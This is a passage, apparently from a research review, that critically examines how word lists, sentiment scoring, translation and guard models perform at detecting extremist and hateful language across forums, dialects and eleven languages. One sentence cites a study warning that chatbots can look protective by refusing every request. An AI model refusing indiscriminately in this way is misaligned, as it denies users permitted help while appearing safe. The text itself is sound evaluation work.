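In the third test, the dictionary categories that best separated the abuse from the harmless essays were *paranoia*, *grievance*, *frustration*, *fixation* and *desperation*. All five were more common in the harmless essays, so the classifier used a lower frequency of these words as a sign of abuse, which the dictionary's designers cannot have intended.

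The category *hate* has a similar problem. According to the word counts in the journal version, its words are most common in the essays (1.83%), followed by the abuse (1.29%) and the posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront (0.84%). *Weaponry* distinguishes the collections better, with 3.00% of the words in the manifestos, 0.87% in the Stormfront posts, 0.55% in the abuse and 0.18% in the essays. The developers therefore advise users to read the categories together and to pay most attention to the openly violent ones.

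Results can also depend on how the software calculates the scores. The preprint and the journal version use the same numbers of manifesto extracts and Stormfront posts. The Stormfront posts score higher than the manifestos on *desperation*, *impostor*, *relationship*, *suicide* and *surveillance* in the preprint but lower on all five in the journal version, with strong statistical evidence both times. The manifestos' average *soldier* score also fell from 0.11 to 0.04, so the developers evidently changed the calculation.

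Only the fourth test applied a classifier to a new setting, and its accuracy there was 0.51 to 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. With the dictionary alone, the classifier flagged nearly all of the Stormfront posts, but also 90% of the neutral ones. With LIWC added, it flagged only 6% of the Stormfront posts and 4% of the neutral ones. The developers think it relied too heavily on categories such as *soldier*, which set the manifestos apart but were less useful for telling forum posts apart. They advised against using the dictionary to classify texts from a new context.

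This test is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks. It changed the target as well as the sample, because a good detector of terrorist manifestos should ignore most Stormfront posts. The 90% figure is also strange. The neutral training set was exactly 500 posts smaller than the neutral collection in the first test, which suggests that the 500 neutral test posts came from that collection. If they did, a change of community cannot explain the false alarms, since the dictionary wrongly flagged only 3% of that collection in the first test, and the test itself may have been flawed. The journal version omits it. High accuracy on one pair of English samples clearly does not guarantee high accuracy on another, but this experiment cannot show how much accuracy falls when the community changes.

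### Violent jihadist and non-violent Salafist videos

Comparing violent jihadists with non-violent Salafists is harder, because the two share much of their religious vocabulary. *Lexical Patterns in (Non-)Violent Extremist Content Online* (2026) applies the Grievance Dictionary to transcripts of both groups' videos. Some videos were originally in English, and others had English translations or subtitles.

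Three categories, *impostor*, *soldier* and *weaponry*, distinguished all the violent jihadist material from the Salafist material. *Deadline* was specific to al-Qaeda, and *suicide*, *surveillance* and *violence* were specific to Islamic State. If two jihadist organisations differ this much, a single profile of violent extremist language is unlikely to fit every movement.

The results probably depend heavily on the comparison group. In the journal version of *The Grievance Dictionary*, words in the category *god* are four times as common in the manifestos as in the neutral posts. In the jihadist study, where both groups are devout, *god* is not among the distinguishing categories in the main findings, as one would expect. A system built on the first comparison could easily treat piety as a warning sign.

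The score of a translated speech also depends partly on the translator. *Fighter* is one of the dictionary's *soldier* words, so a subtitler who translates the Arabic *mujahid* as "fighter" adds a match, while one who leaves it in Arabic probably does not. If jihadist and Salafist videos tend to have different translators, some of the difference between the groups could come from the translations.

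Van der Vegt and colleagues mention another study that translated its texts, in this case German parliamentary speeches, into English before scoring them for verbal aggression. Translation avoids a second word list, but it doesn't show how well the English list's approach would work on the original Arabic or German.

The jihadist study recommends checking the context partly to limit false positives. This matters because a category can differ reliably between two groups and still be almost useless for judging a single text. In the journal version of the dictionary tests, manifestos scored on average 0.23 standard deviations higher than Stormfront posts on *impostor*. There was strong evidence that this difference was real, but if the scores followed normal curves, a random manifesto extract would outscore a random Stormfront post only 56% of the time. For *soldier*, where the averages were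 1.27 standard deviations apart, the figure would be about 82%.

### Comparing scores between regions

Well before the Grievance Dictionary existed, Abbasi and Chen (2007) compiled a list of words and phrases about violence and hate from American and Middle Eastern extremist forums. According to a summary by van der Vegt and colleagues, the Middle Eastern forums scored higher for violence, but the two regions did not differ in hate.

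Those scores are comparable only if the list covers both regions' language equally well, and outsiders cannot check this because Abbasi and Chen did not release the list. Suppose violent words make up 1% of an Arabic forum and 1% of an English one. If the list contains 80% of the violent words that the Arabic speakers use but only 50% of those that the English speakers use, the forums would score 0.8% and 0.5%, and the Arabic forum would appear 60% more violent although the two were the same. Uneven coverage could also hide a real difference behind the equal scores for hate.

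Researchers would first have to show measurement invariance, for example by having bilingual readers rate posts from both regions for violence and then checking whether posts with the same rating get the same score. Without such a check, the higher score is weak evidence that the Middle Eastern forums were more violent.

Chen (2008) avoided part of this problem by comparing two jihadist forums with each other. Chen collected up to 909,039 messages and used 500 of them to build, by hand, a word list for violence, anger, hate and racism. The forum already known to be more radical scored higher on all four. Its reputation provides an independent check on the scores, which the regional comparison lacked. Still, a list built from sample messages tends to fit whichever forum supplied most of its words.

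Van der Vegt and colleagues translated the Grievance Dictionary into Dutch, German and Italian, but could not repeat the English validation tests because they could not find suitable texts. In Italian, no category had an internal consistency above 0.14, and they advise caution with the categories *fixation*, *frustration*, *jealousy* and *loneliness*.

### What comparisons of known groups can show

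In all of these studies, researchers compare groups of writers whose allegiance is already clear and check whether their scores differ. This is a sensible first test, because a list that cannot separate such groups is unlikely to find extremists whom nobody has identified yet. How informative a good result is depends on the comparison group.

Jaki and colleagues (2019, also summarised by van der Vegt and colleagues) compared 50,000 incel messages with 50,000 texts from Wikipedia and random English tweets. The incel messages contained more swearing and anger, but Wikipedia articles contain so little of either that many ordinary forums would probably have produced the same result. *Linguistic analysis of pro-ISIS users on Twitter* compares 105 supporters of Islamic State with 91 random users. The supporters probably differed from the random users in religion and interests as well as in extremism,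 and a word count cannot show which of these explains the differences in their language. Devout Muslims who oppose Islamic State would make a fairer comparison.

*The Language of Violent Jihad* uses a better design, combining word counts with close reading and dividing its texts into those that advocate violence, those that are hostile but non-violent and those that are moderate. The book associates these three sets with stages of radicalisation, but texts by different writers cannot show that anyone moved from one stage to the next.

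Differences between platforms can also look like differences in radicalisation. Müller, Harrendorf and Mischler (2022), in *Linguistic Radicalisation of Right-Wing and Salafi Jihadist Groups in Social Media*, studied German extremists at different levels of radicalisation. They used fake profiles to collect posts from less radical groups on Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte. For highly radicalised people, they took conversations from prosecution files, including forum and messenger app messages. They found that right-wing and Salafi jihadist groups each had their own vocabulary, which indicated different levels of radicalisation.

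Some of the differences between levels may come from the platforms. Pelzer and colleagues compared 21 Facebook profiles of German-speaking Islamists and Salafists with 18 German Salafist Telegram channels. The profiles contained considerably more offensive language and more expressions of emotion. A word list fitted to Facebook could therefore make the Telegram channels look calmer than they were.

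The most useful comparison for police would be between people who write violently and then act, and people who write just as violently but never do. The developers of the Grievance Dictionary call for this test, and *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* notes that researchers know little about such differences online. The main obstacle is a shortage of texts. The Profile Risk Assessment Tool uses word lists to score 30 features of a person's writing and compares the scores with a risk profile based on only 11 politically or religiously motivated offenders. Pelzer and colleagues examined the case files of 72 jihadists convicted in Germany between 2013 and 2018 and found that only a few contained anything the offenders had written on online platforms or in chatrooms.

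## Sentiment scores tested on extremist forums and across languages

Sentiment researchers have come closer than the makers of word lists to the comparison police need. On the Canadian section of Stormfront, they could separate members who had committed violence from active members who were not known to have done so. The work grew out of the Sentiment-based Identification of Radical Authors (SIRA) algorithm.

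### How SIRA ranks a forum's members

*Understanding the Collective Identity of the Radical Right Online* (Scrivens, 2017) describes the calculation, which starts with an analyst choosing keywords for the topics of interest. For Stormfront, Scrivens compiled slurs and neutral terms for Jews, Black people and LGBTQ people, then drew 42 at random for each group. The list leaves out *Black* because the forum's founder is Donald Black, and posts about him would probably have distorted the scores. That reason doesn't apply to other forums, where the same list would be missing an obvious keyword.

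A program called SentiStrength then looks up the words around each keyword, for example the ten before and the ten after, in a sentiment dictionary. Each post gets the average score of the keywords it contains. A post without any keyword gets no score, however hostile it is.

SIRA uses these scores to give each author four marks out of 10, based on percentiles. An author at the 80th percentile for duration, for example, gets 8. The marks for volume and severity each combine a number and a share, worth up to 5 marks each. "Very negative" posts are those more than three standard deviations from the average. The table shows the calculation for an invented member.

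| Component | What SIRA measures | Member's percentile | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment | How negative the member's posts are on average | 70 | 7.0 |
| Volume | Number of negative posts, and their share of the member's posts | 95 and 60 | 4.75 + 3.0 |
| Severity | Number of very negative posts, and their share of the member's posts | 90 and 50 | 4.5 + 2.5 |
| Duration | Days between the first and last negative posts | 80 | 8.0 |
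| Total | | | 29.75 out of 40 |

Percentiles let SIRA pick out the members who stand out on a forum where everyone writes crudely, whereas a fixed threshold would flag nearly everyone. But some members rank highest on any forum, so the most negative members of a gardening forum could score close to 40. SIRA therefore lacks measurement invariance by design, since a score of 30 on one forum doesn't mean the same as a score of 30 on another.

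The shares caused a more practical problem, because someone whose only post is negative has a negative share of 100%. When Scrivens tried the severity component on Stormfront, most of the "most radical" users had written a single, very negative post, so Scrivens dropped the shares.

### What SIRA's trials established

The first trial covered about a million posts by 26,000 users of four Islamic forums. Scrivens and Davies report that the users SIRA ranked as most radical did not fit any simple type. The four components had a respectable Cronbach's alpha of 0.742, but they are bound to correlate to some extent, because every very negative post is also a negative post and an author needs at least two negative posts to have any duration.

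Properly validating the ranking would mean comparing it with independent evidence, such as convictions or the judgement of experts who had not seen the scores. *Identifying Radical Text Online*, the team's own account of the trial by Scrivens, Frank and Davies, reports no such comparison. It calls SIRA a useful way to find users of interest to counter-extremism agencies, but adds that the algorithm cannot detect or predict the sentiment that leads to an act of terror.

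Scrivens applied SIRA to 141,763 posts by 7,014 authors on Stormfront Canada over 15 years. SentiStrength rated 8,644 posts (6.1%) as negative and 238 as very negative. These figures are low for a white supremacist forum partly because of the keyword rule, as only 2,629 authors ever used a listed word. One member wrote 53 of the very negative posts.

Scrivens (2020), in *Exploring Radical Right-Wing Posting Behaviours Online*, then ranked the authors once each by severity, volume and duration, and took the top 100 from each ranking. To check the rankings, Scrivens read the posts of the ten highest and ten lowest scorers in each group. The top scorers for severity often advocate violence against Jews, while the top scorers for volume mostly describe their enemies. This is some evidence that the severity score tracks extreme writing, but weaker evidence that the forum has three kinds of radical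 author. The group averages imply 12,143 negative posts, but the whole forum had only 8,644, so many members must belong to more than one group. Scrivens concludes that it is unclear which kind of author poses the most credible threat.

### Violent and non-violent members of one forum

To learn what members had done offline, the researchers relied on a former violent extremist who had been active in the North American movement for more than ten years. This person went through about 7,000 Stormfront Canada usernames and picked out people whose history they knew. The sample had 49 violent members, who had physically attacked someone, and 50 non-violent members, who were active in the movement but had no known record of physical violence. Together they had written 30,276 posts.

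Scrivens and four colleagues summarise the first comparison for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The violent members wrote 12,617 posts (about 257 each), and the non-violent members wrote 17,659 (about 353 each). The violent members posted more at first but tailed off sooner. Of the posting behaviours tested, only a lower total number of posts was associated with violence. Volume and duration both raise a SIRA score, so the algorithm would probably have ranked many of the non-violent members higher.

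Scrivens, Davies and colleagues (2025) next sorted the members into types by how often they posted and how emotional their posts were. In *Comparing Online Posting Typologies Among Violent and Nonviolent Right-Wing Extremists*, Scrivens (2022) reports 14 "dabblers", 18 "engaged" posters, 14 "committed" posters and four "super-posters" among the non-violent members. The violent group had 21, 11, 16 and two, which adds up to 50 instead of 49. The researchers also sorted members separately by how they wrote about each of three target groups. The table shows the average sentiment of each type, with the non-violent members' score first and the more negative score in bold.

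| Posting type | About Black people | About Jews | About LGBTQ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabblers | −0.34 / **−0.75** | **−1.99** / −1.62 | **−1.36** / −0.73 |
| Engaged | **−0.83** / 0.04 | **−3.02** / −1.53 | **−1.04** / −0.90 |
| Committed | **−0.74** / −0.45 | −1.57 / **−1.80** | −1.52 / **−2.07** |
| Super-posters | **−1.36** / −0.75 | **−2.61** / −1.63 | **−2.24** / −1.96 |

The non-violent members were more negative in nine of the twelve comparisons. Twelve coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, and each violent super-poster score comes from a single person. The table is therefore poor evidence that non-violent extremists are generally more negative, but it gives no support to the assumption that the most negative members are the most dangerous. The strangest score came from seven "engaged" violent members of a white supremacist forum, whose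 posts about Black people were slightly positive on average.

People who read the posts found a similar pattern, which suggests that the score was not just the result of a faulty sentiment program. In a later study, also summarised for GNET, coders labelled 3,000 posts by hand for extremist ideology and for attempts to mobilise people to violence. They recorded 1,328 signs of ideology in the non-violent members' posts and 748 in the violent members'. For mobilisation, the totals were 277 and 157. Non-violent members also wrote more posts that encouraged violence outright (28 to 10). Violent members had a clearly higher count for one sign, the use of extremist slogans, symbols and revered figures (61 to 21).

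Scrivens and Chermak (2025), in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, suggest that violent members keep a low profile because they fear the police, while non-violent ones see themselves as the movement's ideologues. They advise analysts to worry less about frequent posters and more about infrequent ones. They also describe a group of violent members who posted little, but whose calls for violence increased just before they left the forum.

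The advice to look at infrequent posters needs a qualification, because the violent members were infrequent posters only in comparison with other committed activists. Scrivens and Chermak write that violent members are less active than the forum's users in general, but the violent members averaged about 257 posts each, compared with about 20 for everyone who posted on Stormfront Canada. An analyst who concentrated on people with a handful of posts would be looking at thousands of casual visitors and probably missing most of the violent members in the sample.

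The comparisons also depend on one informant's memory, and nobody recorded when the violence happened. Some members may have stopped posting because they were in prison. If so, the drop in posting resulted from the violence and could not have helped predict it.

Evidence from other platforms partly contradicts this. Brown's *Right-Wing Extremism Online* describes a study of 26 people convicted of terrorism-related offences and 54 right-wing extremists without such convictions. Together they had written 180,000 posts on Gab, Discord and Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum. The researchers read 28,000 of these posts, written by eight people from each group. Convicted users posted more hateful content and more threats, while the others debated ideology more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they incited violence.

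Together with the Stormfront study, these results suggest that the link between extreme language and offending varies by platform, even among English-speaking right-wing extremists. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because a person can commit a terrorism-related offence without attacking anyone, and the platforms attract different users.

Brown's team also trained a classifier to tell from a post's topics whether its writer had a conviction. Its accuracy was 84%, but only 65% after adjusting for the larger number of posts by unconvicted users. It classified 92% of those users' posts correctly, and Brown suggests that police could use it to reduce the material they monitor. If the 65% is the average of the two groups' accuracies, as is usual, the classifier recognised only about 38% of the posts by convicted users, and police who relied on it would set aside the other 62%.

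### Why tone says little about danger

A negative score is weak evidence of radicalisation in a country at war, because grief and war reporting are negative too. Researchers collected 2,000 tweets from Syria in May 2014, three years into the civil war, and Arabic speakers labelled 67.5% of them as negative. A system that treated negativity as a warning sign would have flagged most of these tweets.

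SIRA scores only the words near a keyword, which removes posts on unrelated subjects but not posts that condemn or argue against extremist views. If a member of Stormfront writes, "It's disgusting how you people lie about Jews," the program will probably record a negative post about Jews, because *disgusting* and *lie* both fall within ten words of *Jews*. Someone who spent years on the forum arguing with racists could therefore score highly for volume, severity and duration.

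Recruiters have good reason to be pleasant. In one of Brown's examples, an organiser greets another user as "mate", asks who is in charge of a group and ends, "I want to establish contact. Thanks". A sentiment model would not score this message as negative, yet convicted users posted more of this kind of material than the other users did. Sentiment models can also miss slogans, which may contain no emotional words but were the clearest mark of the violent members on Stormfront.

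Tone can still help when a system combines it with other information. In a second project, Scrivens and colleagues collected 2,500 web pages of each of four kinds: pages that supported extremism, pages that opposed it, news about it, and pages on other subjects. A program that used frequent keywords and sentiment scores sorted 80% of the pages correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and recognised 92% of the extremist pages. Negativity alone should fail to distinguish supporters from opponents and reporters. However, the result doesn't show how much the sentiment scores contributed, and whole web pages offer far more text than a forum post. Scrivens, Gaudette and colleagues later called for others to validate sentiment programs and adapt them to new radical communities, in *Searching for Extremist Content Online Using the Dark Crawler and Sentiment Analysis* (2019).

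### Sentiment after translation

All of the forum comparisons above used English-language posts. An agency that wants to score Arabic posts can train an Arabic sentiment model or translate the posts and use an English one. *Sentiment after Translation* (Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2015) compared the two approaches on ordinary social media posts, so its results concern sentiment, not extremism.

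The study used the 2,000 Syrian tweets and 1,200 other posts in Levantine Arabic, the dialect group that includes Syrian speech. At least ten people labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral, and the majority label was used. Other people labelled the English translations. The table shows how often each method's label matched the Arabic speakers' label.

| Text | Judge | Levantine posts | Syrian tweets |
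|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic original | Arabic sentiment model | 63.9% | 78.7% |
| Human translation | English speakers | 71.3% | not tested |
| Human translation | English sentiment model | 68.7% | not tested |
| Machine translation | English speakers | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| Machine translation | English sentiment model | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| None | Always guessing "negative" | 48.0% | 67.5% |

Salameh and colleagues conclude that machine translation followed by an English model is a workable substitute for an Arabic model, since it scored only 1.4 percentage points lower on the Levantine posts and 0.5 lower on the Syrian tweets. Both methods still made many errors. On the Syrian tweets, even the Arabic model scored only about 11 points higher than a program that labelled every tweet negative.

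The English model did better than English speakers on the machine translations, partly because the translation software consistently turned a phrase meaning "Oh God, grant victory to" into "God forsake". English readers took this as negative, but the model had learned from labelled examples that posts containing "God forsake" were positive. A model trained on ordinary English would have no such examples and would probably make the same mistake as the readers. The small loss in the table therefore applies to models trained on text with the same translation errors, not to off-the-shelf English programs run on translated posts. Even a correct label is of limited use to an investigator, who would want to know whether the prayer was for a football team or an armed group.

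Translation also made posts look more neutral. Arabic speakers labelled 10.6% of the Levantine posts neutral, while readers gave that label to 21.8% of the human translations and 27.3% of the machine translations. The share labelled negative fell from 47.9% in Arabic to 36.5% in machine translation, so an analyst who compared a translated forum with an English one could easily conclude that the Arabic speakers were calmer. In the Syrian tweets, the negative share hardly moved but the positive share fell from 22.4% to 14.3%, so no single correction would have suited both collections.

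Some of the errors came from words with two meanings. One writer complained that most relatives are scorpions, but the Arabic word for scorpions can also mean the hands of a clock, and the English translation was a meaningless sentence about relatives and a clock. Translation software has improved a lot since 2015, and a current language model would probably avoid many such mistakes.

The human translations give a better idea of how much sentiment survives a good translation. Their labels matched the Arabic ones 71.3% of the time. Salameh and colleagues point out that this is close to the 73.8% agreement among the Arabic speakers, and infer that translation affects sentiment only moderately. This comparison probably understates the loss. The 73.8% is the average share of individual labellers who chose the majority label, while the 71.3% compares one majority with another. Majorities are more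 stable than individuals, so two panels of Arabic speakers would probably have matched more than 73.8% of the time.

*How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2016) found that adding machine-translated English sentiment lexicons improved Arabic sentiment models. A translated word list can therefore be useful as one of several inputs to a model trained on Arabic examples, because the model can learn to ignore the list's bad entries, which a program that only adds up the scores cannot do.

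### Sarcasm and national varieties of English

Misunderstandings arise even without translation. Joshi (2025), in *Are you joking, mate?*, recalls moving to Australia after more than 20 years of studying English and answering a colleague's "how are you going?" with "I am taking a bus."

Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built *BESSTIE* because researchers had no labelled sentiment data for comparing varieties of English. It contains labelled texts in Australian, British and Indian English for testing whether language models recognise sentiment and sarcasm. Srirag and colleagues report that models do worse on Indian English, which they attribute to its larger number of dialect features and its mixing of languages. They advise caution in using the data for high-stakes applications.

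Joshi's article says more broadly that AI fails to understand sarcasm in varieties other than American English. BESSTIE contains no American texts, so a comparison with American English requires other test sets, which may be easier for reasons unrelated to dialect. The difference between Indian English and the other two varieties is more reliable because it comes from a single benchmark.

Sarcasm matters for detection because it reverses the sentiment of the words. Under a report of a bombing, "such lovely peaceful people, as always" is a hostile remark about a whole community, but a model that scores the literal words will rate it as praise. Readers often need local knowledge to see the reversal. *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) therefore adds written explanations to sarcastic Australian and Indian texts, to test whether a model can identify what the writer is implying as well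 as label the text correctly.

*Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) reports that models were less accurate on reviews with a higher proportion of emotional words. Someone who scores texts by counting such words would expect the reverse. A likely reason is that people with mixed feelings use both positive and negative words. The models did better on longer reviews, which give more context, whereas Eisenstein's word-counting rule had done worse on longer texts. This suggests that language models use context that a word count discards.

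Newer tests cover more than sentiment. Gupta (2025), in *EnDive*, found that language models consistently did worse on dialect versions of test questions than on the same questions in Standard American English. Gupta removed dialect versions that were nearly identical to the standard ones, which made the test sharper but probably also made the gap larger than it would be for ordinary posts. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, tested seven recent models on Australian and Indian slang, using 377 examples from the web and 1,492 that they generated. They describe the gaps in models' handling of non-standard varieties as systematic. Models have improved quickly since these studies, so the gaps may already be smaller. The studies provide evidence about how models handle non-standard varieties, a step on which sentiment-based detection depends, but none of them measured the detection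 of extremism.

### African languages and Arabic dialects

For many languages, problems arise before anyone trains a model. For *AfriSenti*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, including Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, and had native speakers label their sentiment. Twitter's software could identify only one of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, Amharic. Searches for Algerian Arabic words also returned Tunisian, Moroccan and Modern Standard Arabic tweets, which native speakers had to remove by hand. Without this filtering, a monitoring system would apply an Algerian word list to several other dialects without its users knowing.

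Muhammad and colleagues note that many researchers regard basic sentiment classification as a solved problem, with accuracy as high as 97.5% in some fields. Figures like these come from tidy texts, such as film reviews, in well-studied languages. On the African tweets, even native speakers often disagreed. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 in most of the languages and was lower still in Oromo, which is spoken in Ethiopia. When people disagree this much about a tweet's tone, a model's "errors" partly reflect differences of opinion, and a threshold is much less precise than it looks.

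The way the researchers found the tweets may also make word lists look more effective than they are. Searches for very common words sometimes returned too many neutral tweets, so for several languages the team searched for words from sentiment lexicons. Tweets collected this way contain listed words more often than ordinary tweets do, so a list tested on them will seem to miss less than it would in practice. For Kinyarwanda and Xitsonga, the project's only lexicons were translations.

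More than 200 people competed to classify the tweets. *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023) reports that the top-ranked teams used pre-trained language models, which learn general patterns from large amounts of text before training on the labelled examples. *AfroBench* (2023) tests large language models on the same task using written instructions. One version tells the model to label a text positive if it expresses "happiness, satisfaction or optimism". A model that followed this instruction perfectly in all 14 languages would label a post celebrating a massacre as positive.

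## The same kinds of test sentence in eleven languages

When a system does worse on ordinary posts in one language than in another, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the language or some other difference between the posts. Muhammad and colleagues, for example, used different methods to find African tweets in different languages. Hate speech researchers partly avoid this problem with functional tests, which are sets of short written cases that each check whether a system handles one specific use of language. Results are easier to compare across languages if experts write the same kinds of case in each one.

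The test cases contain no recruitment messages, so a good score would not show that a system can find radical content. A bad score is more informative, because a system that confuses an insult with a complaint about that insult will probably also confuse an extremist slogan with a news report about it.

### A hateful and a harmless use of the same word

To decide what *HateCheck*, their English test suite, should cover, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to challenge it. The team drew up 59 possible tests from the interviews and earlier research, and kept 29. They left out humour because whether a joke is hateful is a value judgement, and a test sentence needs an answer that hardly anyone disputes.

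Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and implicit hate. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that share words or form with hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" has the same form as "I hate immigrants", and "We fought hard for queer rights" shares a word with the attack "That's only natural for a queer like you". Most sentences come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, which the team filled with each of seven groups. Five annotators checked every sentence. After the team removed disputed sentences and others from the same templates, 3,728 remained.

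The systems of the time did badly. Perspective, Google's scoring service for abusive comments, correctly allowed only 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. SiftNinja, a commercial rival, flagged only 13% of the harmless sentences but missed 91% of the hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues warn against reading too much into good results, since passing a test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness.

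*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the English test cases to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, a native speaker with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. In the German cases, the same profanity appears in a curse against Jews and in a cheerful remark about sex. The targeted groups also vary, with lower-caste people in the Hindi cases and indigenous people in the Spanish ones. The Arabic is Egyptian, and the Hindi is in Latin letters. The ten suites have 36,582 cases in all.

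The team dropped reclaimed slurs, and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. This removed some of the in-group language that outsiders are most likely to misread, so the test suites probably make systems look better than they are.

Unlike the English suite, the new suites kept disputed cases. At least two of the three annotators rejected the expert's label for 21% of the French cases, compared with 0.7% of the Italian ones. The experts blamed most of the disagreement on annotators who had not followed the instructions.

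### A word list in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five systems on the English and multilingual suites. The simplest system flagged any sentence that contained a word from the stricter part of HurtLex, a list of offensive words in more than 50 languages, developed largely by translation from Italian. The researchers had first removed very common words, such as *people*, from the list. The second system was a toxicity classifier trained on 14 languages.

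The other three were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. Two are from the Qwen3Guard family, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The third, PolyGuard, has 7 billion.

For each language, the researchers used 882 to 973 harmless contrast cases and 138 to 145 cases of implicit hate, although in most languages they tested the guard models on only a random sample of the harmless cases. For four of the systems, the table gives the percentage of harmless cases flagged, followed by the percentage of implicit hate cases missed.

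| Language | HurtLex | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 51.8 / 42.1 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 / 54.3 | 61.8 / 18.6 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Spanish | 36.5 / 62.9 | 55.7 / 29.3 | 30.5 / 9.3 | 63.5 / 4.3 |
| Italian | 32.5 / 75.0 | 46.5 / 38.6 | 26.1 / 11.4 | 59.1 / 1.4 |
| Dutch | 30.8 / 67.1 | 39.1 / 37.1 | 25.1 / 10.0 | 58.9 / 2.1 |
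| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 / 75.4 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 25.6 / 12.3 | 63.6 / 3.6 |
| French | 21.1 / 73.6 | 41.9 / 54.3 | 30.3 / 12.1 | 63.0 / 5.0 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 40.7 / 45.7 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.0 / 100.0 | 57.7 / 18.6 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

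The word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless English cases but only 39.3% of the hateful ones, so a match was slight evidence that a sentence was harmless. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases it flagged and the share of harmless cases it did not flag, was about 43%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Across the eleven languages, balanced accuracy ranged from 43% to 53%.

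Lengthening the list did not help. When the researchers put the very common English words back, misses fell to 45.7% but false alarms rose to 70.2%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.42. Most of the implicit hate the list caught contained a group name, such as *gay* or *black*, and the same words caused many of the false alarms.

This is a hard test for a word list, which would presumably do better on slurs than on implicit hate. The choice of test sentences also favours the researchers' argument against word lists and their company's interests. However, they tested none of the company's products and released their code and results, so others can check the figures.

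The false positive rates don't apply to ordinary posts either, because experts wrote the contrast cases to resemble hate, and most posts don't resemble it. A list that flags half of the contrast cases might flag very few posts on a gardening forum.

### Why a low false positive rate can mean that a system reads nothing

The word list's two errors, flagging harmless cases and missing hate, are closely linked. It flagged more harmless cases in English and Mandarin than in the other languages, and also missed the least hate there. It flagged the fewest harmless cases in Arabic and Hindi, where it missed all the hate. Sabadin and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.91 between the two errors. This measure compares the order of the languages on one error with their order on the other, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the exact reverse.

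If a program flags sentences at random, its false positive rate and its miss rate always add up to 100%, so a language with more false positives must have fewer misses. For example, if the program flags 40% of sentences in one language and 5% in another, its false positive rates are 40% and 5%, and its miss rates are 60% and 95%. These rates differ even though the program is equally bad at detecting abuse in both languages. For HurtLex, the two rates added up to between 95% and 114% in every language, close to the total for random flagging. Whether a language's speakers get mostly false alarms or mostly missed abuse therefore depends on how many of the language's common words are on the list.

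HurtLex gives the most extreme false impression of fairness in Hindi, where its false positive rate is zero because the list and the test sentences are in different scripts. All three guard models give a similar impression, since they flagged fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language but missed more hate there. The 2026 study *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* warns of the opposite illusion in chatbots, which can look protective by refusing every request.

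The toxicity classifier shows the same trade-off for a different reason. It scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and flags those that score at least 0.5. The typical harmless case scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so it was flagged in Portuguese but not in French. The classifier therefore lacks measurement invariance, meaning that the same score does not indicate the same level of toxicity in every language.

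Adjusting the threshold for each language would make the rates more even, but it would not help the classifier tell hate from harmless speech. The researchers measured that ability by the chance that a random hateful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It ranged from 0.52 in English to 0.64 in the highest-scoring language, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Larger guard models gain little in Arabic and Hindi

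The next table uses the same measure to show how much the guard models improve on the older methods. It gives the average for nine languages and separate figures for the two with lower results. The figures for HurtLex and the annotators are balanced accuracies, because neither gave the sentences scores. The annotators are the native speakers who checked the suites while they were being built.

| Judge | Nine other languages | Arabic | Hindi (Latin letters) |
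|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The large Qwen3Guard averaged 0.81 across the nine languages, compared with 0.65 for the small one, but the score rose by only 0.04 in Arabic and did not improve in Hindi. The larger model also missed more implicit hate in both languages (63.4% instead of 49.7% in Arabic, and 77.1% instead of 72.1% in Hindi), because it flagged less of everything. A buyer who looked only at the average could miss that speakers of these two languages got almost none of the improvement.

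The sentences were probably not the cause. Annotators separated the Hindi cases better than the Mandarin ones (0.92 against 0.85), yet the large Qwen3Guard scored 0.80 in Mandarin. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hateful Hindi cases, but it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones.

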